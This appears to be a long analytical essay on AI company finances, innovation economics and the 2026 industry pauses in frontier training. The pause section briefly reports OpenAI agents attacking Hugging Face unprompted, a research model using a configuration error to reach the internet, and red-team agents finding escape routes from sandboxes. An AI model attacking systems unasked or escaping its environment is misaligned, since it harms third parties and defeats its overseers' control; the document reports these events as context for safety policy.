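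The contracts also make a shortfall expensive. If Anthropic were breaking even on revenue of $141 billion and usage fell by 10 per cent, it would lose $14.1 billion of revenue and save about $2.8 billion in selling costs. It would still owe nearly the whole compute bill, leaving it with a loss of about $11.3 billion. Such a fall is a real possibility because usage fees make up 79 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, and many customers can cut their use without breaking a contract. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast in early 2026 that a company in his position could go bankrupt if its growth forecast was "off by a year".

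### Whether demand is close to saturation

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, after growing by 144 per cent in the previous quarter. The amount of revenue added also fell, from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, so the percentage did not fall only because revenue was growing from a larger base.

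The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) describes two possibilities for Anthropic. Demand for its products, including its programming tool Claude Code, may still be growing exponentially, in which case the company can easily pay for its compute. Demand may instead be nearing saturation, and the company could then struggle to meet its commitments.

thezvi offers a third explanation, that the slowdown was temporary. Customers disliked several of Anthropic's models that summer, OpenAI released a strong competitor, and some people think AI use dips seasonally. He expected sales to recover after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

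The October figures are evidence against saturation. Anthropic's run rate rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion in a month. Three months at that percentage rate would increase it by 48 per cent, nearly the same as in the third quarter, so growth had neither stalled nor returned to its earlier pace. But one month is a short record, and a few large customers can make a run rate based on 28 days jump.

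Lower prices also explain a little of the slowdown. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its third-quarter revenue. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown about 52 per cent. A shortage of compute may also have held back sales, although that is hard to measure from outside the company.

Existing customers cannot keep raising their spending as they have. Those who pay by usage spent about nine times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. At that rate, a business that went from spending $1 million to $9 million would spend $81 million a year later. Anthropic tells investors to expect slower growth. It also expects to lose some revenue by enforcing its rules better, because 5 to 7 per cent of its sales in the first nine months of the year came from customers it later found to be breaking them.

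If thezvi is right that weaker models cost Anthropic sales, its revenue depends partly on frontier development. The company would then have a commercial reason to keep training, but it would also have to spend some of the 85 cents left after serving costs just to keep its customers. The next section considers how much it would need to spend if rivals disappeared.

### OpenAI, the cloud companies and their lenders

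OpenAI is much further from passing the test. Zitron released its audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them, although OpenAI has not filed them publicly. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, which means it spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue.

The gap appears to have grown in 2026. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) cites reporting by The Information that OpenAI may use up to $45 billion more cash this year than it takes in, on annual revenue of about $35 billion. That shortfall would be about 80 per cent larger than earlier forecasts. The figure is second-hand, and a cash shortfall differs from an operating loss because it can include the full cost of equipment that a company will use for years. Even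 so, OpenAI's customers do not appear to be paying for its frontier development in 2026.

The large cloud companies are in a stronger position. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can finance much of their capital spending on data centres and chips from older businesses such as online shopping, search and office software. They recover the money over several years, partly by renting the machines to developers. Because they spread the cost of chips in their accounts over the years they expect to use them, they can report a profit on AI long before their customers have paid for the equipment.

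Even these companies now borrow heavily. Világgazdaság reports that companies had issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by early December. The large cloud companies issued $279 billion of it, more than two and a half times what they issued in all of 2025. They can repay that debt from their other businesses if AI earns less than expected, but smaller companies have less to fall back on. In three months, the extra interest investors wanted for the risk of lending to the chip-rental company CoreWeave rose by 5.57 percentage points, and for the software company Oracle by 1.78. On $10 billion of new borrowing, CoreWeave's increase would add $557 million a year in interest.

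Anthropic gets some of its chips without borrowing to buy them. Hindustan Times describes how a company created for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chip designer Broadcom guarantees most of the debt. The first of these deals raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion on the day Anthropic published its prospectus. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom might have to repay the lenders.

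The same computers can therefore appear in several totals. The lenders count their $35 billion as AI debt, the chipmaker counts much of it as sales, and Anthropic counts the rent among its commitments. Adding these totals would greatly exaggerate how much money the AI industry needs from its customers.

### Suppliers who invest in their customers

Broadcom also invested in Anthropic, joining AMD, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other suppliers in buying $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering in November 2026. Amazon had already invested about $18 billion and promised up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions. Google had already invested about $23 billion and promised another $20 billion. Anthropic pays both Amazon and Google for compute.

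Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic are circular financing of the same kind as Nvidia's. They total $76 billion, including everything the two companies have promised. Anthropic's minimum payments to them were $224.5 billion in the October filing. Even if Anthropic spent every invested dollar on these payments, it would cover only about a third of them. Customers or other investors would have to pay the rest.

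Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their cloud customers, and these sales made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The cloud companies keep a fee, which accounts for most of the rise in Anthropic's selling costs from $120 million to $3.2 billion in a year. The customers provide the money, so these sales are less circular than they look. But some customers are start-ups spending their investors' money, so part of Anthropic's revenue would shrink if investors lost interest in AI.

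The greater danger, as with Nvidia, is that a supplier would lose on its investment and its sales at the same time. If demand for Claude disappointed, Google's stake in Anthropic would lose value and Google would have spare computing capacity to sell. Google would then have a reason to keep Anthropic in business through easier terms or more investment, but it would have less money to do so.

### How long money already raised would last

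Anthropic was able to raise money without its suppliers' help in November 2026. Its public offering of $81.3 billion was the largest ever (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). About $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Those proceeds, the suppliers' $26 billion and the $131.9 billion it held at the end of September gave Anthropic around $237 billion.

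Anthropic's cash would keep frontier development going for years even if sales stopped growing. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year, about $44 billion would be left for compute after selling and other costs. Anthropic would be short by about $26 billion in the first year and $72 billion in each year after that, so its cash would last until around the autumn of 2030. It could last longer if the company cancelled the SpaceXAI deal or drew on the $77 billion of further notes that Amazon, Broadcom and Google have agreed to buy. Managers would probably cut spending well before the money ran out. But a fall in share prices like that of November 2026 would not stop Anthropic from training new models, since it already has the cash.

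Slowing down could even help Anthropic's finances at first. Világgazdaság reports that the company has postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January, and suggests that slower development could let it earn more from its existing models. In the first half of 2026, each dollar of compute used to serve customers brought in about $6.80. If Anthropic had moved a tenth of its estimated training and research compute to serving, and had sold all of it at the same prices, it would have earned about $4 billion more. That is an upper limit, because extra capacity would eventually push prices down. The gain might also not last if customers left for newer models. Anthropic must pay for most of its compute whether it trains or not, so a long pause would do little for its finances unless customers used that compute instead.

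### Serving current models and building better ones

Anthropic's revenue more than covers the cost of serving its current models. At the selling costs of early 2026 and with the same usage, it could have cut its prices by about 80 per cent and still covered serving and selling. If it had only run existing models, it would still have needed engineers, security staff and offices, but it would have had $10.7 billion in six months to pay for them. Because Anthropic rents its machines, its serving costs also include much of what the owners need to replace worn-out chips. It is unclear from OpenAI's overall losses whether its revenue covers serving, because those losses also include research spending.

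Customers paid for nearly all of Anthropic's frontier development at its 2026 scale. In the third quarter, it was spending about $39 billion a year on compute for all purposes, and it would have made a profit without the donation charges. If it held its compute budget at that level and kept its customers, it could keep building better models without new investors. The same budget would also buy more computing power each year as chips improved. This is good evidence for the weak claim that development would continue at some rate.

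The strong claim needs more than that. Anthropic has signed contracts that will roughly triple its compute bill by the end of the decade, and its customers have not yet shown that they will pay for it. OpenAI depends on outside funding even for its current work. Without investors who expect further growth, OpenAI would have to cut its frontier development severely. Anthropic could probably continue, but it would not have signed contracts this large.

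Investors need far more growth than Anthropic needs to pay its bills. Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030. It assumed that Anthropic would keep only 40 to 50 cents of each dollar after direct costs, and a higher margin would lower the requirement. But buyers in November valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including staff share options. If revenue reached $158 billion and stayed there, Anthropic could meet its contracts and keep training new models while its shareholders lost much of their money, as the first owners of the fibre networks did.

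## What would drive frontier development if rivalry eased

A company that can afford to train a better model may still prefer to keep the money. Customers paid for nearly all of Anthropic's frontier development in 2026, but Anthropic was competing for those customers with OpenAI, Google and several Chinese developers. Without competitors, it could train less and pay the savings to its shareholders. Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether a company without competitors would invest more or less in new products.

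### What a monopolist gains from a better product

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives the main reason to expect less frontier development if rivalry eased. A monopolist that launches a better product loses the profit it was making on the old one. Suppose it earns $80 million a year, and a better product would earn $100 million. Inventing that product would gain it only $20 million a year, while a newcomer who took over the market would gain the full $100 million. If the research costs the equivalent of $50 million a year, the newcomer would pay for it and the monopolist would not. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the *replacement effect*.

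Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) that a monopolist must also consider what happens if a newcomer makes the invention. Suppose the two would then share the market, with the newcomer earning $50 million a year and the monopolist $20 million. The newcomer would pay up to $50 million a year for the invention. The monopolist would pay up to $80 million, because it would earn $100 million with the invention and only $20 million if the newcomer got it.

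This reply gives little reason to expect development to continue if rivalry has ended, because the monopolist invests only out of fear of a newcomer. The monopolist might also patent the invention and never use it. The argument also fits AI poorly. A developer can't patent a level of capability, so a newcomer can train an equally capable model of its own.

In *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that patenting in British industries rose with competition up to a point and then fell. To explain this, they modelled two companies that are either level in technology or one step apart. Suppose a leader earns 60 and a company that has fallen behind earns nothing. If level companies compete weakly and earn 40 each, pulling ahead raises a company's profit by 20. If they compete hard and earn 10 each, pulling ahead raises it by 50, so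 both try harder to innovate. But a company that is behind now gains only 10 by catching up, instead of 40, so it tries less.

The leading AI developers are closely matched. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. If Aghion is right, easing competition between companies like these would slow them down, though it might encourage developers further behind.

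### Intel without AMD

Some of the best evidence against Arrow comes from personal computer processors, almost all of which Intel and AMD made. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) estimated what would have happened if AMD had never existed, using quarterly data from 1993 to 2004 on the companies' prices, production costs, market shares and chip speeds in standard tests.

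In Goettler and Gordon's model, each company sets a price and a research budget every quarter. A larger budget raises the chance that the company's chips will improve by one step, or about 20 per cent. A company that has fallen behind improves more easily because it can learn from the leader. Buyers compare new chips with the ones they already own, and some wait because they expect better or cheaper chips soon. The researchers adjusted buyers' tastes and the companies' research ability until the simulated market resembled the real one, then ran the simulation again without AMD.

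Without a rival, Intel would have improved its chips 4.2 per cent faster, at 0.624 steps a quarter instead of 0.599, which is only one extra step in ten years. To do so, it would have spent about twice as much on research as it and its rival spent together. Prices would have been 50 per cent higher, and buyers would have been worse off by about $12 billion a year.

Intel would have kept innovating without competition from AMD because processors don't wear out. In 2004, 82 per cent of computer purchases replaced an older machine. Someone whose computer still works has little reason to buy another unless it is much better, so Intel was also competing with the chips it had already sold. Without AMD, it could have charged more for each upgrade.

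The result depends on conditions in that market. If there had been many more first-time buyers, Intel could have sold them its existing chips, and the monopoly would have innovated less than the two companies did. Competition also produces more innovation in the model if buyers care much more about quality and less about price. Goettler and Gordon also simulated two equally able companies and made it harder for the one behind to learn from the leader. At one setting, those companies innovated 11 per cent faster than the monopolist.

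Later events also give some reason for doubt. AMD was weak for much of the following decade, and Intel's mainstream desktop processors stayed at four cores (the units that do the computing) until 2017, when Intel moved to six a few months after AMD launched a successful eight-core chip. Intel also had manufacturing problems in those years, and most software made little use of extra cores, so weak competition may explain only part of the delay.

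### Selling AI by use

Customers who pay for AI by use don't own the model. A business that stops paying Anthropic can't keep running Claude, so Anthropic can charge for the same model every month without persuading anyone to upgrade. The need to sell upgrades, which kept Intel innovating in the simulation, mostly disappears, and Arrow's replacement effect returns.

In a version of Goettler and Gordon's model where buyers keep nothing from one quarter to the next, stronger competition made the leading company innovate faster. This suggests that the leading AI developer would slow down if competition eased. It also casts doubt on the downward half of Aghion's curve, which did not appear in this version. Much of that decline comes from the assumption in Aghion's model that a leader never innovates.

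Some parts of AI are durable. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained files, and anyone who has downloaded one can run it indefinitely. If all but one developer stopped work, old open models would limit what the remaining developer could charge, but they would not force it to improve its own models, because they could no longer catch up. Chips are durable too. Nvidia's customers already own many, so it needs better ones to keep selling, even if AI developers have stopped competing. Better chips would also make each training run cheaper.

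The replacement effect is also weaker when a new product does work that the old one couldn't. Suppose a monopolist's current model earns $80 million a year, and a better one that could also do tasks only people can do now would earn $200 million. The extra $120 million a year would easily justify $50 million of research. An AI monopolist would still compete with human workers, much as Samuel Insull's near-monopoly in Chicago competed with gas lamps and steam engines. It would have a reason to improve its models for as long as people were doing valuable work that AI could not.

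Anthropic's sales appear to support this. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. But customers will usually choose the newer of two models at similar prices, even if the older one would do. The figure doesn't show how much less they would have spent if the newer model had not been released.

### Motives that need no rival

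Demand for harder tasks is the clearest remaining reason to build more capable models. Cutting serving costs is mostly a reason to make cheaper versions of existing ones. Halving the cost of serving paying customers in the first half of 2026 would have saved Anthropic about $1.2 billion, roughly a tenth of what it spent on research, training and other operating costs. When compute is scarce, the gain is larger, because the same machines can serve twice as many customers. But a monopolist short of compute could raise its prices instead.

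Research into making models cheaper can still advance the frontier. According to one estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year. If compute prices stay the same, a developer that spends $900 million on a model can train its equal for $300 million a year later, or spend $900 million again and get a model that would have cost $2.7 billion the year before.

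Developers also want better models for their own work. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart that shows the median researcher's spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August, which would be $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. He guesses that the steepest rise came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers had a use for greater capability before any customer did. However, much of their work is building the next model, so they need some other reason to want that model. A developer that used AI to design medicines or trade shares would have a motive less tied to building models.

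Founders may care about things other than profit. According to thezvi, one special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the company sells to the public. They could therefore keep training new models when other shareholders wanted dividends, or slow down when those shareholders objected. Dario Amodei, one of the founders, has called for the industry to pace its development, so the founders might well use their control to slow down if rivals did too.

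Scientific ambition is a reason to build more capable systems, but it rarely attracts as much money as frontier development requires. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, cost roughly $5 billion to build over about a decade. Anthropic was spending that much on compute every seven weeks in the third quarter of 2026. Governments and universities could pay for a lot of AI research out of curiosity, but probably not for the largest training runs.

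### Whether AI could drive its own development

If AI made research much cheaper, weaker motives would be enough to sustain it. Arrow's monopolist refuses to spend $50 million a year to gain $20 million, but if AI systems cut the cost of the research to $15 million, it will go ahead even with no competitor.

*Recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same, would take this further. The 15 per cent threshold in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* comes from multiplying three quantities. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute if

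return to research × research gain per index point × 6.5 > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the paper sets the return at 1. The figure of 6.5 measures how much a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises as algorithms improve, and corresponds to about 4.5 points each time their efficiency doubles. The research gain per point must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

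To estimate the actual gain, the paper starts from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and the scores of Anthropic's models rose by 16 points over roughly the same period. Productivity therefore grew by about 9 per cent per point, compounded, so the three quantities multiply to about 0.59.

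A loop of that strength would multiply other research effort without replacing it. In the model's steady state, with training compute held constant, algorithmic efficiency grows at

growth of other research inputs ÷ (1 − 0.59).

If research inputs, such as researchers and compute for experiments, grow by 10 per cent a year, efficiency grows by about 24 per cent. If they stop growing, progress continues but gradually slows. A company with a fixed budget could therefore keep improving its models for some time, which supports the weak claim, that development would continue at some rate.

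The fourfold figure is very likely too high, according to the paper, but the benefit of each extra index point also seems to be rising. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, describes the calibration as very loose and says a long, rapid acceleration remains possible.

Early tests of AI agents working alone gave more modest results. The Decoder reports that METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR estimated that each 1 per cent speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that pick the low-hanging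 fruit. More capable models have appeared since, so these tests are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

Compute could also limit the loop, because some algorithms help only in very large training runs. In an extreme case the paper considers, capability equals compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. However good the algorithms become, capability can then never exceed 100 with 10 units of compute, or 400 with 20. A company that stopped buying compute because it had no rivals would eventually reach such a limit.

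Rivalry is also one reason companies are trying to build this loop. On thezvi's reading, "closing the loop" is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the prospectus also warns that recursive self-improvement could pass flaws from one model to the next, or produce models too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them. A company with no rivals could take longer to evaluate its models without losing customers.

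### Evidence that rivalry sets the pace

Developers often name their rivals as the reason they can't slow down. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training while competitors pressed ahead, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to companies without similar constraints. thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does.

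These statements are convenient, because a company that wants to move fast can blame its competitors. Market data are better evidence. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. The Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Open models handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, so many customers were paying extra for a better model.

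A developer with a short lead has to keep spending to hold it. Suppose a new model costs $3 billion to train and earns an extra $1 billion a month until an open model matches it. If that takes four months, the developer makes $1 billion after training costs and then needs another model to keep earning extra. If no one caught up, the same model would make $9 billion after training costs in its first year and could go on earning after that. The developer might still train a successor to win new kinds of work, but it could wait until the successor was clearly worth the cost.

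Competition also lowers prices. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 per cent in September. A monopolist would have less reason to cut prices. Higher prices would leave it more money for research, as in the Intel simulation, but fewer customers would use AI, and some might never come to depend on it.

### Whether there is a race to win

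Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues against treating AI as a contest that one country must win. Edison and Ford got rich, but neither electricity nor the car gave one country lasting control, and every developed country now has both. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. The essay argues that AI is usually more like the stealth bomber, because a country two years behind still has systems that are only somewhat worse. The exception is a rapid takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming.

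The essay predates GPT-5, and two years is now a much larger gap than it was then. Its main argument still seems sound if self-improvement remains below the threshold for acceleration. However, it shows only that coming first may not bring lasting power, not that companies would improve their products without competitors. Carmakers have competed for more than a century without a finish line, and that competition is one reason cars kept improving.

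*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks what leading in AI would mean. One country might have the best model while another has more robots, more factories or wider use of AI in hospitals and schools. Even AI-driven drones need minerals, components, energy and trained people. If national power depends mainly on those things, a government that fears a rival should spend more on them and less on frontier models. State rivalry would then encourage diffusion more than frontier development.

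Governments may still act as though the best model will decide everything. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger, and that democracies could slow down only by the size of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That lead may be small. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, though the figures are old and benchmark scores can hide important differences. The Apollo programme showed that a government will fund a race even with little evidence that its rival is competing.

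### If only one kind of rivalry ended

If commercial rivalry ended while state rivalry continued, the surviving American developer would probably spend less on frontier development than several competitors do now. It could keep its customers without releasing a new model every few months. Fear of China would give the government a reason to press the developer for faster progress and to buy systems that ordinary customers didn't need. But Washington could not easily replace the private money now going into AI, so this pressure would probably offset only part of the slowdown. A merger of American companies would not be enough to end commercial rivalry, because Moonshot and other Chinese developers compete for the same customers.

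If state rivalry ended and companies kept competing, the pace of development would change less at first. Developers would still fear losing customers to each other, and customers and investors would still pay for most of the work. Investment that depends on the hope of a decisive national advantage would fall, and so might military orders. The larger effect would be political, because a government that no longer feared falling behind could limit training without believing it was helping an enemy.

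If both ended, frontier development would probably continue, but well below its 2026 pace. AI that could do harder tasks would still be worth paying for, and AI would keep making research cheaper. The surviving developer would have good reason to train another model when it expected new sales to cover the cost, but little reason to commit hundreds of billions of dollars to compute before it knew whether customers wanted the result.

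## Whether an AI slowdown would last

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back frontier development in the second half of 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training twice, for two weeks and then for 11 days, and Anthropic delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks. Each acted alone while its rivals kept working. A slowdown with a different cause could last much longer.

### Five causes of a slowdown

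| Cause | What would restart development | What would hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| One company's choice | Customers and staff leaving for rivals | The company's own fear of a disaster |
| An industry agreement | A member's suspicion that another is cheating | Each member's confidence that the others are complying |
| A law or treaty | Lobbying, a change of government, or a country that breaks the deal | Penalties, and the effort of repealing a law |
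| A loss of investment | Profits or cheaper chips that bring investors back | Losses that make lenders cautious |
| Fading state rivalry | Competition for customers, or a new foreign threat | Governments that feel free to limit training |

In other industries, falling investment has led to very long slowdowns. American internet carriers still spend less than they did in 2000, and American utilities ordered no nuclear reactors in the 1980s or 1990s. Nobody had to enforce either slowdown, because nobody wanted to pay for more. But an AI crash would probably cut safety research along with training, and the slowdown would end when investors regained confidence, whether or not the models had become safer.

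Competing companies that agree to slow AI development may break competition law, because they would be jointly holding back a product. If rivalry between states faded, companies would still compete for the same customers, so the main effect would be to make a law or treaty easier to adopt.

### The pauses and proposals of 2026

In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without being asked to. In August OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, on models it meant to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the pause lasted two weeks and that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when the company announced the slowdown. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said the company had also paused a quarter of its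 production engineering projects to free engineers for security work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

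- outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress;
- democratic governments seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. He thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger, and he was not asking for a halt.

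The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported Amodei's call. The US and Chinese governments mattered most, and neither supported it. President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

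Eight days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI began another pause. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research environments, so that it could find the weak points first. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and ways to reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed those flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The public learned of the restart only on 23 October.

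AI companies kept releasing new models throughout the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than seven weeks after it resumed training. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as OpenAI's new frontier model for the hardest projects. The next day, Google announced Gemini 4 Neon. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes the model as offering frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost. It was the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

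Counting releases overstates how fast the frontier moved. Neon is a mid-tier model, and the research firm Artificial Analysis described its gain over Google's existing Carbon model as small. But the top scores on the firm's Intelligence Index rose. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored about 57. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

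On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he says no particular incident caused the delay and Anthropic will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research.

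In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also set out five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of the most powerful models. He still considered a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Altman and Brockman replied within hours. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. Under their plan, a company would have to prove it had dealt with the risks of one level of capability before moving to the next. They wanted common safety standards so that a cautious company would not lose to a careless one. But UA.News points out that they did not explain what role governments would play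 or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

As of early December 2026, Anthropic's delay was still running.

### How much such short pauses can prove

These pauses show that a leading developer can stop an important part of its training and keep its business going. Existing models earned money in the meantime, and other models were far enough along to release. OpenAI also returned close to the top of the rankings within weeks.

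These pauses are poor evidence that competition would break a longer one. OpenAI restarted after finishing the repairs it had stopped to make, so it might have restarted even without rivals. Neither company paused long enough for many customers to leave. Models from Anthropic and Google overtook GPT-6 Astra, but most of the work on them probably came before OpenAI's September pause.

Outsiders also can't confirm what Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. It adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, as a risk to investors, before presenting it in November as leadership on safety. The delay is more likely to be real because a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal penalties, but how much development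 Anthropic lost is still unknown.

The same critic mentions a longer case, in which Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei said in October that the delay had probably lost the company much of its lead of several months. So a company will sometimes give up a real advantage. But Anthropic was delaying a release, and could still use the model and develop others.

### What a six-week delay costs

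Suppose the length of the tasks that a developer's models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every four months, or about 122 days. A delay of 42 days then costs a factor of

2^(42 ÷ 122) ≈ 1.27.

If the developer recovers none of the lost time, its models on any later date could have handled tasks about 27 per cent longer without the delay. For example, models that can complete 10-hour tasks today would reach 40 hours in eight months without the delay. With it, they would reach only about 31.5 hours by then and would need another six weeks to reach 40.

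Continuing research during the six weeks reduces the loss. If it produces improvements that would otherwise have taken two weeks of later work, the developer ends up four weeks behind and the loss falls to about 17 per cent. Amodei expects smaller-scale research to make up some, but not most, of Anthropic's delay.

Stockpiled computing power can reduce the loss further. Suppose the training run would have taken 12 weeks on the chips available in November. If new chips arrive during the delay and enlarge the cluster by half, the run takes eight weeks. It starts six weeks late but finishes only two weeks late, and the loss is about 8 per cent. A cluster twice as large would finish on the original date. These figures optimistically assume that training speeds up in proportion to the number of chips. However, Anthropic has contracts for far more compute than it uses today.

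A delay also differs from a lower rate of progress. The table compares how much task length would grow from the same starting point if the developer did not slow down, if it stopped for six weeks and never made up the lost time, and if its doubling time rose from four months to six.

| Time from the start | No slowdown | Six-week delay | Doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 times | 6.3 times | 4 times |
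| 2 years | 64 times | 50 times | 16 times |
| 3 years | 512 times | 403 times | 64 times |

After the delay, the developer stays six weeks behind where it would have been. If doubling slows instead, the developer is four months behind after one year and a year behind after three. A company would need almost nine six-week delays to gain one of the extra years Amodei wants.

Anthropic's six-week delay is much smaller than its acceleration. WPXI reports that METR reviewed the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Six weeks is 11.5 per cent of a year, so at the faster rate Anthropic would still make nearly 1.8 times as much progress in that year as at its old pace.

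### Waiting periods and limits on compute

Amodei's proposed law would make a company wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful new model to help build later ones, though the company could use the model for safety and security work in the meantime. A government agency could make the wait much longer. UA.News reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, and that Amodei compares the mechanism to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

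Research would not stop during the wait, because staff could still use the previous model. If the new model makes research faster by some multiple, the time lost in each generation is

waiting period × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up).

| Speed-up from the new model | Lost with a 14-day wait | Lost with a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 12.5 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 37.5 days |
| 4 times | 10.5 days | 56 days |

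At a modest speed-up, Amodei's rule would slow each model less than Anthropic's current delay does. But it would apply again to every major model and have more effect as AI did more of the research. Suppose a new model could build its successor in 30 days and worked ten times as fast as the old one. A 75-day wait, with the old model doing the work in the meantime, would extend those 30 days to 97.5. The waiting period is mainly protection against this kind of drastic acceleration. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, notes that most recent outside reports cannot rule it out within one or two years.

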